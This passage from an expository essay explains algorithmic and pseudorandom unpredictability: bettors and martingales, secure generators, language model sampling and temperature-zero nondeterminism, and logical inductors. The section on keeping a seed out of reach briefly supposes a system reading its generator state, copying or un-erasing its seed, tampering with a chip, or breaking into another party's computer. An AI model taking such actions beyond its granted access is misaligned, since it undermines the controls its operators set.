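The first six bits are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the sequence repeats 010 forever. After both round 3 and round 6, the last bit is 0 and bettor 1 has 1.5 times as much as bettor 2. The rule's next choice depends only on the last bit and this ratio, so it repeats the same loop. Every loop leaves each bettor with 37.5 percent of what they had at its start.

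The sequence is random only relative to the bettors it was built against. Because it repeats every three bits, a third bettor can watch three rounds, then always stake half its capital on the bit from three places earlier and win every bet. Starting with one unit, it has about 57,000 after 30 rounds.

We could add the third bettor to the pool. The first three bits stay the same because that bettor hasn't started betting. In round 4 the combined capital is 1.625 and a 0 would raise it to about 2.06, so the program outputs 1. The sequence becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the total falls from 3 to about 0.22 in eight rounds. But a fourth bettor could run this new program to predict its bits.

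### Defeating every fast bettor at once

To stop this from going on forever, the program can play against an infinite list of bettors. Nies and Stephan (2017) do this in *Closure of Resource-Bounded Randomness Notions Under Polynomial Time Permutations* for every bettor that runs in polynomial time, meaning that after *n* bits it takes at most about *nᵏ* steps for some fixed *k*. They call a sequence polynomial-time random if no such bettor succeeds on it.

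List these bettors as *B*₀, *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on. Each starts with 1 unit, and the program follows the weighted sum

*L* = *B*₀ + *B*₁/2 + *B*₂/4 + *B*₃/8 + ...

The weights add up to 2, so *L* starts at 2. A weighted sum of martingales obeys the same fairness condition, so at least one choice for the next bit doesn't raise *L*. The program outputs 0 if that doesn't raise *L*, and 1 otherwise. *L* therefore never exceeds 2. Since *Bᵣ*/2ʳ is part of *L*, the capital of *Bᵣ* never exceeds 2ʳ⁺¹, so no bettor on the list can pass every bound.

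The program never has to calculate all of the sum's infinitely many terms, because it lets the bettors in one at a time and each keeps its original 1 unit until it joins. At any stage only finitely many have joined, and the rest contribute a known constant. A successful bettor still succeeds if it starts late, because missing a finite number of rounds changes its later capital only by a constant factor.

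The program needs more time than any bettor on its list because it has to simulate more and more of them, but it doesn't need much more. Nies and Stephan note that if *h*(*n*) is a reasonable time limit that grows faster than every polynomial, some polynomial-time random sequence can be computed within it. One such limit is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, which overtakes *n*²⁰ when *n* passes about a million and eventually overtakes every other fixed power.

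The list contains every polynomial-time bettor, including those with this program's source code built in. Such a bettor has the system's perfect self-model, but it can't run the code fast enough to keep up with the bets. The same construction works if the bettors can look up an endless record *X*, as long as the program can too. So a sequence computed from *X* can be random relative to *X* if the bettors have less time than the program.

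This improves on the pi program in one respect. The proof covers every fast forecasting method, known or unknown, whereas nobody has proved that distant digits of pi can't be forecast quickly. But the guarantee applies only in the long run. The proof allows bettor *B*₃₀ to make up to two billion units, and the program ignores this bettor completely until it joins. A real system makes a finite number of choices, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular stretch of them will be hard to forecast.

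Defeating a single known bettor takes much less computation. Lutz's Measure Conservation Theorem shows how to construct a sequence on which a bettor that starts with less than 1 unit never reaches 1. At each step, a program approximates the bettor's capital after a 0 and after a 1, then picks the bit with the smaller value. The approximations become more precise at each step so that the total error stays within a fixed margin. If the bettor runs in polynomial time, so does the program. Such a program can't defeat all polynomial-time bettors, because one of them could run it to predict its bits.

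Betting and compression also stop being equivalent under a time limit. Nandakumar and colleagues compare two measures of how much information a sequence contains per bit. One is based on the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence in polynomial time, and the other on how unfair the game can get before no polynomial-time bettor can win. Without a time limit, the two measures agree for every sequence. With one, the betting measure is never lower, and it is strictly higher for some sequences if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The gap can be almost one bit of information per bit of the sequence. This is because printing a sequence from a short description may be quick even when finding that description from the bits seen so far is slow. The cryptographic generators in the next section rely on the same difference.

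### Randomness relative to another sequence

More generally, a sequence *A* is random relative to a sequence *B* if no effective bettor succeeds on *A*, even if it can look up any bit of *B* at any point. For example, *A* could be a system's choices and *B* a record of the noise inside it.

Michiel van Lambalgen proved in 1987 that this relation is symmetric. He showed that the sequence *A*₀*B*₀*A*₁*B*₁..., which alternates bits from *A* and *B*, is Martin-Löf random if and only if *B* is Martin-Löf random and *A* is Martin-Löf random relative to *B*. Swapping *A* and *B* doesn't affect whether the interleaved sequence is random, so when both are random, either each is random relative to the other or neither is. So if the noise helps to forecast the choices, the choices also help to forecast the noise.

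Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this is surprising because being able to compute one thing from another usually doesn't mean you can do the reverse. Someone who knew which programs eventually stop could compute the members of any set that a program can list, but knowing the members of one such set usually isn't enough to work out which programs stop.

One half of the proof is simple arithmetic. Suppose that, given the first *m* bits of *B*, a program can describe the first *n* bits of *A* in only *n* − *c* bits, where *n* is at most *m*. We can then describe the first 2*m* bits of the interleaved sequence with

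- the short description of *A*'s first *n* bits (*n* − *c* bits),
- the first *m* bits of *B* in full (*m* bits), and
- the rest of *A*'s first *m* bits in full (*m* − *n* bits).

The total is 2*m* − *c*, so the interleaved sequence is compressible too.

The other half starts with a bettor that wins on the interleaved sequence and has to produce one that wins on *B* alone, or on *A* with the help of *B*. A bettor on *B* alone can't see *A*, so Chakraborty and colleagues have it average the original bettor's capital over every possible *A*. If this average grows without bound, the new bettor wins on *B*. They show that if it doesn't, *A* isn't random relative to *B*. After a hundred bits, the average covers 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, too many for any bettor with a realistic time limit.

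### Why a time limit breaks the symmetry

The same difficulty affects a closely related theorem about finite strings. Symmetry of information states that for *n*-bit strings *x* and *y*,

*K*(*x*, *y*) = *K*(*x*) + *K*(*y* | *x*) ± *O*(log *n*),

where *K*(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* when given *x*. Because *x* and *y* can swap places, *x* contains about as much information about *y* as *y* does about *x*. According to Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, the classical proof relies on exhaustive search and doesn't carry over to limited time. There is strong evidence that the theorem fails for programs that must run in polynomial time, but a proof would settle long-standing open problems. Researchers have proved that it fails for a measure by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's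 running time to its length, and for a randomized version of that measure.

One-way functions show why we should expect this. If *y* = *f*(*x*) for such a function, a fast program can compute *y* from *x* but can't find an *x* that gives a particular *y*. A program with no time limit could try every possible *x* until it found one that fits.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove, without unproved assumptions, that van Lambalgen's theorem fails for infinite sequences under time limits. They build *A* and *B* so that passages from *A* reappear much later in *B*. A bettor on *A* that can consult *B* doesn't have time even to write out the copy's address, so *A* is random relative to *B*. A bettor on the interleaved sequence has time to look back at the original passage when the copy arrives, so it wins. *B* is therefore random and *A* is random relative to *B*, but the interleaved sequence isn't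 random, which the original theorem rules out.

This counterexample depends heavily on how bettors look things up, and Chakraborty and colleagues worry that some of the failures they find have little to do with time-limited computation itself. They propose another kind of martingale, which can look ahead in the sequence but cannot bet on any bit it has already seen. This restores one direction of the theorem, but the other still fails by essentially the same construction.

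The theorem can also fail when bettors have no time limit. Bauwens (2015), in *Uniform van Lambalgen's theorem fails for computable randomness*, finds that it fails for bettors who may take as long as they like but whose capital must be computable. Buss, Cenzer and Remmel (2014), in *Sub-computable Bounded Randomness*, study bettors limited to a polynomial amount of memory, and others limited to programs in which every loop's length is fixed before the loop starts. In both cases, one direction of the theorem holds and the other fails. The symmetry seems to be a special feature of Martin-Löf's strict definition rather than a general property of unpredictability.

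### A random sequence computed from another

Nies and Stephan describe a more extreme asymmetry, in which one random sequence completely determines another, but knowing the second doesn't make the first any more predictable. Their result depends on the assumption that BPP contains every yes-or-no problem that ordinary programs can solve within some time limit that grows faster than every polynomial, such as *n* to the power log₂ *n*. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with high probability if it may toss coins. Under this assumption, coin tosses would let a fast program solve every such problem that a somewhat slower program can solve without them.

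If this is true, there are sequences *A* and *B* such that no polynomial-time bettor succeeds on *A*, and no polynomial-time bettor succeeds on *B* even with access to *A*, but a polynomial-time program can compute every bit of *A* from *B*.

To get *A*, they take a polynomial-time random sequence that can be computed within the larger time limit. By the assumption, a fast coin-tossing program can also compute *A*, and repeating its calculations reduces the chance of an error on the *n*th bit to 2⁻ⁿ. They then choose a sequence *B* on which even exponential-time bettors with access to *A* cannot win without limit, and feed the program bits of *B* in place of coin tosses, with a fresh block for each bit of *A*. Only a tiny fraction of possible blocks give a wrong answer. If *B* contained such blocks infinitely often, an exponential-time bettor could use *A* to work out which blocks give wrong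 answers, bet on them and win without limit. Since this is impossible for *B*, the program makes only finitely many mistakes, which a finite table can correct.

This can't happen with Martin-Löf randomness. If *B* is Martin-Löf random relative to *A* and *A* is computable from *B*, then *A* is so close to computable that it isn't random.

If a system computes its choices *A* from internal noise *B*, the result implies that the choices would look random to fast observers without the noise record, and that watching the choices would not help those observers bet on the noise. The choices are still not random relative to the noise, because a fast bettor with *B* can compute each choice and double its money, just like the bettor that could run the program.

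Under the same assumption, Nies and Stephan construct a polynomial-time random sequence that stops being random when its bits are reordered. Its bits come alternately from a highly random sequence *B* and from a rule that a coin-tossing program could follow. In the original order, too little of *B* appears before each rule-based bit to supply the coin tosses. The new order puts a long enough block of *B* before each rule-based bit, so a fast bettor can calculate that bit almost every time.

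Most complexity theorists expect the assumption to be false. They think BPP contains only problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time without coin tosses, but nobody has proved this. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 include one showing that coin tosses add no power to programs with very little memory. That result doesn't settle what coin tosses add to programs with limited time. Nies and Stephan also show that if every problem solvable with polynomial memory were solvable in polynomial time, then no reordering that is quick to compute in both directions could stop a sequence from being polynomial-time random. Most theorists also doubt that condition.

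## Can a system hide a random seed from itself?

The polynomial-time random sequences in the last section defeat every fast bettor, but only because the program that generates them uses more computing time than any bettor has. A system that must choose left or right within a millisecond doesn't have time for this, but it can run a pseudorandom generator, which quickly stretches a short seed into a long string of bits, and keep the seed secret. A forecaster without the seed may do no better than guessing, even if it has the generator's full source code and far more computing time than the generator uses.

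A self-model could therefore contain every line of the system's code and leave out only a seed of perhaps 128 bits. The self-model is then in the position of an adversary that cryptographers already design against. *Crypto Basics 1* (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026) states Kerckhoffs's principle, a 19th-century rule that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if an adversary knows everything about it except the secret key and the random bits.

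### The next-bit test

The standard definition of a secure generator comes from Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*. A generator receives a random seed of *n* bits. A predictor knows the generator but not the seed, sees the output up to some point and guesses the next bit. The generator passes the next-bit test if, for every polynomial-time predictor and every position in the output,

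Pr(correct guess) < 1/2 + *μ*(*n*),

where *μ*(*n*) eventually shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*.

A sequence can look random and still be predictable. A classic generator computes each number from the previous one by the rule *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *axᵢ* + *b* mod *n*. Its numbers look random when the constants are well chosen, but Blum and Micali cite a proof by Plumstead that an observer can work out the sequence even without knowing *a*, *b* or *n*.

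Andrew Yao proved that a generator that passes the next-bit test also passes every other statistical test that runs in polynomial time. To see why, suppose a test outputs "generated" 10 percentage points more often for a generator's 1,000-bit strings than for coin tosses. Start with 1,000 coin tosses and replace them one at a time, from the left, with generated bits. Over the 1,000 replacements, the rate of "generated" outputs rises by 10 points, so at least one replacement raises it by 0.01 points or more. To predict the bit at that position, we keep the generated bits before it, toss coins for it and all later bits, and run the test. If the test outputs "generated," we guess the bit we tossed for that position, and otherwise we guess the opposite. We are right at least 50.01 percent of the time. As the seed grows, this edge over chance shrinks too slowly for the generator to pass the next-bit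 test.

A secure generator can therefore replace true randomness in any polynomial-time program, because a program that behaved noticeably differently would itself be a test that the generator fails. Programs with very little memory don't need a generator to solve yes-or-no problems. This follows from the October 2026 result in the last section, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists as L = BPL. But a program that hides a choice still needs a secret, however little memory it uses.

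### Building a generator from a hard problem

Blum and Micali's generator relies on a calculation that is easy to do and seems hard to reverse. Let *f*(*x*) be the remainder after dividing *gˣ* by a prime *p*. Recovering *x* from *f*(*x*) is the discrete logarithm problem, which has no publicly known efficient solution on ordinary computers when *p* is large and well chosen.

A small example uses *p* = 19, *g* = 2 and the seed 4. Applying *f* repeatedly gives the states 4, 16, 5, 13, 3 and 8. Each state from 1 to 9 gives the bit 1, and each state from 10 to 18 gives the bit 0. The bits are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the generator outputs them in reverse order, as 110101.

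The security proof depends on this reversal. Suppose a predictor is given the bits from 8, 3 and 13, and can guess the next one, which comes from 5. Someone who knows only 13, which is *f*(5), can calculate those three bits by running *f* forward, then give them to the predictor to learn which half of the range contains 5. Blum and Micali show that for large primes, any efficient way to identify the correct half with better than even odds could be used to compute discrete logarithms efficiently.

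The generator is therefore secure if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, which nobody has proved. A large enough quantum computer could compute them easily. Other generators rely on other problems, but all of them require one-way functions, whose existence Moraitaki and Pulling describe as widely believed but unproven. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. P ≠ NP isn't known to imply that one-way functions exist, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, whereas a generator must be hard to predict for a typical seed. P versus NP was still open when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported speculation that AI had made discoveries too dangerous to publish.

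Assumptions about particular functions can also fail. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they don't affect the US government's standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. The companies are withholding their methods, and their statement doesn't mention pseudorandom generators. But a system that found such a weakness in its own generator could predict its choices without reading the seed.

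### How long the seed must be

Even if the generator has no such weakness, a forecaster can try every seed until one fits the bits it has already seen. An 8-bit seed has only 256 possible values, so this takes at most 256 trials. After 20 bits of output, the chance that any of the 255 wrong seeds also fits is about 1 in 4,000. The forecaster can then use the seed that fits to calculate the rest of the output.

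Each extra bit doubles the work. The times below are for a machine that tests a trillion seeds per second.

| Seed length | Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | less than a nanosecond |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 0.004 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

A billion of these machines working together would take about 11 billion years to go through every 128-bit seed.

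These figures assume that every seed is equally likely. If a program computes its 128-bit seed from the time of day in whole seconds, there are only 86,400 possibilities, fewer than for a 17-bit seed. A system that knows roughly when it started would need even fewer trials.

If the self-model can read the seed, the seed's length makes no difference. The system can run a second copy of the generator and predict every future bit with the same amount of computation it takes to generate it. This is much easier than predicting the output of the pi program, because programmers design generators to be fast. Making one left-or-right choice per second for a year requires about 31.5 million bits, or 4 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can generate in well under a second.

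### Keeping the seed out of reach

A system can lack its seed for several reasons, and whether it stays ignorant depends on what it can inspect or change.

The system might read a noisy physical process at the moment of choice instead of storing a seed. *Pseudorandom Generators* gives radioactive decay and the delays between keystrokes as examples, and notes that current processors contain a hardware random number generator. Raw noise is often biased, but software can correct this. If each reading is independently a 1 with probability 0.7, the program can take readings in pairs, output 0 for the pair 01 and 1 for the pair 10, and discard the rest. The pairs 01 and 10 each have probability 0.21, so the program is equally likely to output 0 or 1.

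Inspecting its own code and memory doesn't help this system predict the number, which doesn't exist until the system reads the noise circuit, but inspecting the hardware might. Blum and Micali imagine someone betting on a coin in midair, using a powerful computer to photograph it and calculate its motion, and suspect that this bettor might win 51 percent of the time. Sensors on a noise circuit could give a system a similar edge unless the noise is quantum. A system that can change itself could also take the reading early and store it, or replace the circuit with a fixed list of bits. It could then predict its later choices, although the fixed list wouldn't help it predict what the circuit would have produced.

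The seed could also be in a part of the system that the self-model cannot read, such as a separate chip that returns one bit per request. The next-bit test covers this case, since the rest of the system can record every bit it receives and still be unable to predict the next. This protection ends if the system gains access to the chip's memory. It can then copy the chip's contents and run the copy to see the next bit, without having to understand what it copied. It can also request a bit and then restore the chip to its earlier state, so that it knows what the next request will return.

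Erasing the seed after use hides past choices but not future ones. While the seed exists, any part of the system that can read it can predict the choice. After the erasure, the system can't recalculate what it drew, though it may have kept a record. A generator that keeps running can replace its internal state after every bit with a one-way function of that state, then erase the old state. Anyone who reads the current state can calculate all later bits but not the earlier ones. To make later choices unpredictable too, the system needs fresh noise. A system with full access to itself can defeat erasure by copying the seed beforehand, finding it in a backup or disabling the instruction that deletes it.

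Finally, another party could hold the seed and send the system one bit at a time. The system could not find the seed by reading or rewriting itself. It could stop asking for bits and choose by a rule of its own, but it still could not predict the bits it declined. To predict them, it would have to break into the other party's computer or persuade that party to reveal the seed.

But the other party can now forecast the system's choices. To prevent this, the system and the other party can each supply a secret bit, with the system going left if the bits match and right if they differ. If the other party's bit is a fair coin toss, the system can't predict the result better than chance, whatever bit it supplied. The other party can't either, if the system's bit is also a fair toss and is hidden from the other party, even if the system's self-model knows it. Moraitaki and Pulling describe the one-time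 pad, an unbreakable cipher that uses this operation to hide a message. Each side must fix its bit before seeing the other's, since otherwise whoever chose second could decide the outcome.

### Where a language model's randomness comes from

A language model's network outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of one. Separate code called the sampler usually then picks the token using a random number *r*. Simmons treats the sampler as deterministic and takes *r* from a source such as a pseudorandom generator, so the prompt and the list of *r* values together determine the whole reply.

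The network never receives *r*. It receives the result of a draw only when the chosen token is added to its input for the next step.

A model that can run programs on the computer that serves it might be able to read the generator's state. It could then compute the next *r* and combine it with the next token's probabilities to forecast that token. To forecast a long reply, it would also need to run a copy of its network, because each token changes the probabilities for the ones after it. A model can also write its own seed string into its reply, as a later section describes, but the network can read that seed.

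Temperature is a sampler setting that controls how much the draw matters. At temperature *T*, the sampler replaces each probability *pᵢ* with

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*).

Temperatures below 1 make the more likely tokens even more likely, and temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. If the network gives "left" a probability of 70 percent and "right" 30 percent, a temperature below 1 raises the probability of "left" above 70 percent, and a temperature above 1 moves it toward 50 percent.

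| Temperature | Probability of "left" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 0.21 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the sampler takes the most likely token instead. That choice doesn't depend on *r*, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

### Why replies vary at temperature zero

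In practice, replies often vary anyway. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

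The ranking of tokens varies because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects how a graphics chip divides up long sums and therefore how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost tied, a small rounding difference can change which one comes first, and the rest of the reply then continues from different text. Many engineers assumed that the ranking varied because the chip runs many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one of these chips, every result was identical.

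*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's replies. The problem is worst for models that reason at length before answering, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same replies. The replies are unpredictable to a single user, and to the network, only because neither has information about how busy the server is. Rounding is therefore a poor substitute for a secret seed. It affects the output only when tokens are nearly tied, and anyone who controls the server's traffic can influence the result. Engineers can also remove this variation by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, as Thinking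 Machines Lab has shown, though this slows the server somewhat.

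## What happens when an agent predicts its choice and does the opposite?

Every generator in the last section depends on a secret, and a system that can read its own seed can predict its own choices. In the 2020 talk mentioned earlier, Scott Garrabrant describes a substitute for a coin that has no seed to hide. The agent forecasts the probability that it will go left. If the forecast is below 50 percent it goes left, and otherwise it goes right. Replacing 50 percent with another threshold *p* gives a biased coin:

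go left if the forecast probability of left is below *p*, and right otherwise.

Like the contrary program, this agent reads a forecast and acts against it. The contrary program's forecaster had to name a direction, so it was always wrong. Here the forecast is the probability that the agent goes left, and a forecast of 50 percent can be right on average whichever way the individual choices go. If the forecasts stayed well below *p*, the agent would go left every time, so the forecasts would be too low. If they stayed well above *p*, it would go right every time, so they would be too high. Garrabrant concludes that a forecaster that learns from its mistakes must move toward *p*, and that the agent will then go left with probability *p*.

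### An agent that counts its own choices

Whether this works as a coin depends on the self-model that makes the forecasts. A very simple one counts how often the agent has gone left and applies Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of left as

(lefts so far + 1) / (rounds so far + 2).

With a threshold of one half, the agent behaves like this:

| Round | Lefts so far | Forecast of left | Choice |
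|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | right |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | left |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | right |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | left |

The agent alternates forever. It goes left exactly half the time, as intended, but anyone who watches a few rounds can predict the next one. With a threshold of 70 percent, the agent repeats a ten-move cycle in which it goes left-left-right three times and then left once more. It goes left exactly 70 percent of the time, and its choices are again easy to predict.

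We could improve the self-model by giving it a memory, with one count for rounds that follow a left and another for rounds that follow a right. It would apply Laplace's rule to the relevant one. With a threshold of one half, the agent no longer alternates, but after a few rounds it repeats right, right, left, left forever. A longer memory only makes the cycle longer. If the self-model keeps a separate count for every possible string of ten moves, the agent eventually repeats a cycle of 2,048 moves, in which each string of eleven moves appears exactly once. An onlooker who remembers eleven moves, one more than the self-model does, can then predict every choice.

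An agent that does the opposite of what it predicts avoids only the patterns its self-model can learn, so an onlooker who can learn more patterns may still predict its choices.

### The forecaster's side of the contest

Since the 1980s, statisticians have studied the same contest from the forecaster's side, asking whether a forecaster can stay calibrated when the outcomes depend on its forecasts. Their examples often use rain instead of an agent's choice. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) gives the usual definition of calibration. If left counts as 1 and right as 0, a forecaster is calibrated when, for any range of probabilities, the average of (outcome − forecast) over the rounds with a forecast in that range approaches zero as the number of such rounds grows.

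Like Dawid, Oakes argued in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no forecasting method can be calibrated on every sequence. The counterexample given earlier is Garrabrant's agent with a threshold of one half. Every forecast is at least 50 percentage points off, always too low before a left and too high before a right, so the errors within each group never average out.

A forecaster can fail this badly and still get the overall frequency right, as Laplace's rule does. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, gives a more extreme example. Its forecaster gives left a 100 percent chance if the number of lefts so far is greater than the sum of its past forecasts, and 0 percent if it is smaller. When the two are equal, it can choose either forecast. If it always chooses 0 percent in a tie, its forecasts against Garrabrant's agent alternate between 0 and 100 percent.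 It is completely confident and wrong in every round, yet its average forecast and the frequency of lefts are both one half.

A forecaster can escape the counterexample by randomizing. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomizes can keep its forecasts as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes are. The opponent may know the forecaster's odds of choosing each forecast, but must act without seeing which one the forecaster chose.

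V'yugin reproduces an argument by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer that explains why randomizing helps the forecaster. If the opponent had to announce its probability *q* of going left before the forecaster spoke, the forecaster would simply forecast *q*, and nobody who bet against that forecast could expect a profit. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a game like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomize, it doesn't matter which side reveals its odds first. So the forecaster must have a way of randomizing that does almost as well when it goes first.

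A little randomness is enough to keep forecasts calibrated. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster found that the forecaster can calculate a definite probability and then round it at random, such as reporting 50.4 percent as either 50 or 51. But V'yugin proved that the rounding has to become finer without limit for the calibration error to approach zero. If the possible forecasts always stay at least Δ apart, an opponent who knows the odds can keep the error from shrinking below Δ/4. For forecasts in whole percentage points, that is a quarter of a point.

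Garrabrant's agent can't use this solution because it reads the forecast itself, not just the odds. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), calibration is well known to be impossible when the opponent also sees the result of the forecaster's randomization. A designer could hide the result from the part of the agent that chooses, but that agent would already have a source of randomness.

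### Forecasts that stay close to the threshold

Vovk and colleagues' solution needs no randomness. They test forecasts with a bettor, as in the theory of martingales. In each round the bettor announces a stake *S*(*q*) for every possible forecast *q*. A positive stake is a bet on left and a negative one is a bet on right. The forecaster sees these stakes before choosing a forecast, and the bettor then gains

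*S*(*q*) × (outcome − *q*).

Vovk and colleagues require the stake to vary continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in *q* can't make the stake jump. If the bettor would bet on left at some forecasts and on right at others, the stake must be zero at some forecast in between, and the forecaster chooses that one. If the bettor would bet on left at every forecast, the forecaster chooses 100 percent, since a bet on left at those odds can't win anything. If the bettor would always bet on right, the forecaster chooses 0 percent. The bettor therefore can't profit in any round, whatever the agent does.

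The table applies a simplified version of Vovk and colleagues' algorithm to Garrabrant's agent. For each possible forecast *q*, the bettor adds up the past errors (outcome − forecast), giving more weight to rounds with forecasts close to *q*. The total is its stake, so it bets on left at *q* if the agent has gone left more often than predicted when the forecast was near *q*. Vovk and colleagues take the weights from a bell curve, but the table uses 1 minus the distance between the past forecast and *q*, which is easier to calculate by hand. The algorithm allows any first forecast, and we start at 50 percent.

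| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of left | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 58% | 36% | 54% | 40% | 53% | 43% |
| Choice | right | left | right | left | right | left | right | left | right | left |

The forecasts approach 50 percent from both sides. Each one is still wrong in the same way, because the agent always goes left after a forecast below 50 percent and right after any other. But as the forecasts converge, it takes more and more precision to tell those below 50 percent from the rest. Vovk and colleagues conclude that no observer who measures the forecasts with finite precision can detect the bias.

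The agent still alternates, because this bettor checks only whether the forecasts match the frequencies, not whether a left tends to follow a right. Vovk and colleagues note that forecasts can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring useful information, and they also let the bettor's stakes depend on such information. If the stakes could depend on the last move, a bettor could exploit the alternation, and the forecaster would have to respond to it. But an onlooker could then look for patterns in the last two moves, and so on, as with the counting self-models. The agent's choices would be as good as coin flips only if the forecaster could withstand bettors using any pattern an onlooker might look for.

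### A market that no efficient trader can beat

The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues is a forecaster of this kind. It assigns probabilities to every sentence in a formal language, including those about what a program will do and about the inductor's own probabilities.

The probabilities are prices in an imaginary stock market. A share of a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The market sets new prices every day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works out which sentences are true. On day *n* it might list every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

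The traders are programs that try to profit from bad prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. For example, suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader that bought one share a day would risk only what it spent before the theorem prover confirmed the sentence, and would make 50 cents a day from then on. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, where "efficient" means that the time a trader takes to prepare its order for day *n* grows only polynomially with *n*.

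A trader's order is a demand curve, which specifies how many shares the trader would buy or sell at each possible price. The curve has to be continuous, for the same reason as in Vovk and colleagues' game. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, and a trader orders one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any other price. This trader would trade at every price. A continuous curve that goes from buying to selling has to pass through zero, and the market can set its price at that point.

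When there are many sentences, a trader's demand for shares in one may depend on the prices of the others, so all the prices have to be set together. Garrabrant and colleagues adjust proposed prices with a rule that raises each price by the number of shares traders would buy, lowers it by the number they would sell, and keeps it between \$0 and \$1. Because the demand curves are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, traders buy only shares that cost \$1 and sell only shares that cost \$0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit.

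A computer can find prices close enough to the fixed point by trying one set after another. At these prices, the traders' combined portfolio gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, so it gains less than \$1 over all time.

The algorithm covers every efficient trader by combining an infinite list of them into a single portfolio. It adds them one at a time, limits how much each can lose, and gives later traders less and less weight. Nies and Stephan used much the same method to defeat every fast bettor with one sequence. Their program chooses each bit of the sequence so that the bettors don't gain, whereas a logical inductor sets only the prices, and the outcomes come from a theorem prover.

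### Why the price of a choice settles at the threshold

Now let the agent use a logical inductor as its self-model. On day *n*, it looks up the price of the sentence "the agent goes left on day *n*." It goes left if the price is below *p*, and right otherwise. The sentence is therefore true exactly when its own price is below *p*. Write *χₙ* for this sentence and *Pₙ*(*χₙ*) for its price on day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, in a theorem they call Paradox Resistance, that if

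*χₙ* is true if and only if *Pₙ*(*χₙ*) < *p*

provably holds for every *n*, then

*Pₙ*(*χₙ*) → *p* as *n* → ∞.

Their example uses a threshold of 80 percent. Suppose the price were 70 cents on infinitely many of the days. The sentence would be true each time, because 70 is less than 80, so a trader could buy a share for 70 cents and receive \$1. By waiting for each payment before buying again, it could make 30 cents a time forever while never risking more than 70 cents. If the price were 90 cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false each time, and a trader could sell shares for 90 cents that would turn out to be worthless. Since no efficient trader can exploit the market, neither can happen. The same argument rules out any other price that stays a fixed distance from 80 cents on infinitely many days.

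That explains why the price gets close to 80 cents, but the agent's choice depends on whether the price is above or below 80 cents. The agent goes left at 79.9999 cents and right at 80.0001 cents. A trader can't buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, because its demand curve is continuous and hardly changes between prices so close together.

It could still buy or sell on all the days, or on days that it picks in some other way. When the price is about 80 cents, a buyer gains about 20 cents if the agent goes left and loses about 80 cents if it goes right. If the agent goes left on a fraction *f* of the days the buyer picks, the average gain in dollars is about

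0.2*f* − 0.8(1 − *f*) = *f* − 0.8.

The buyer profits if *f* is reliably above 80 percent, and a seller profits if it is reliably below. So the price must appear to every efficient trader to have an 80 percent chance of being just under the threshold.

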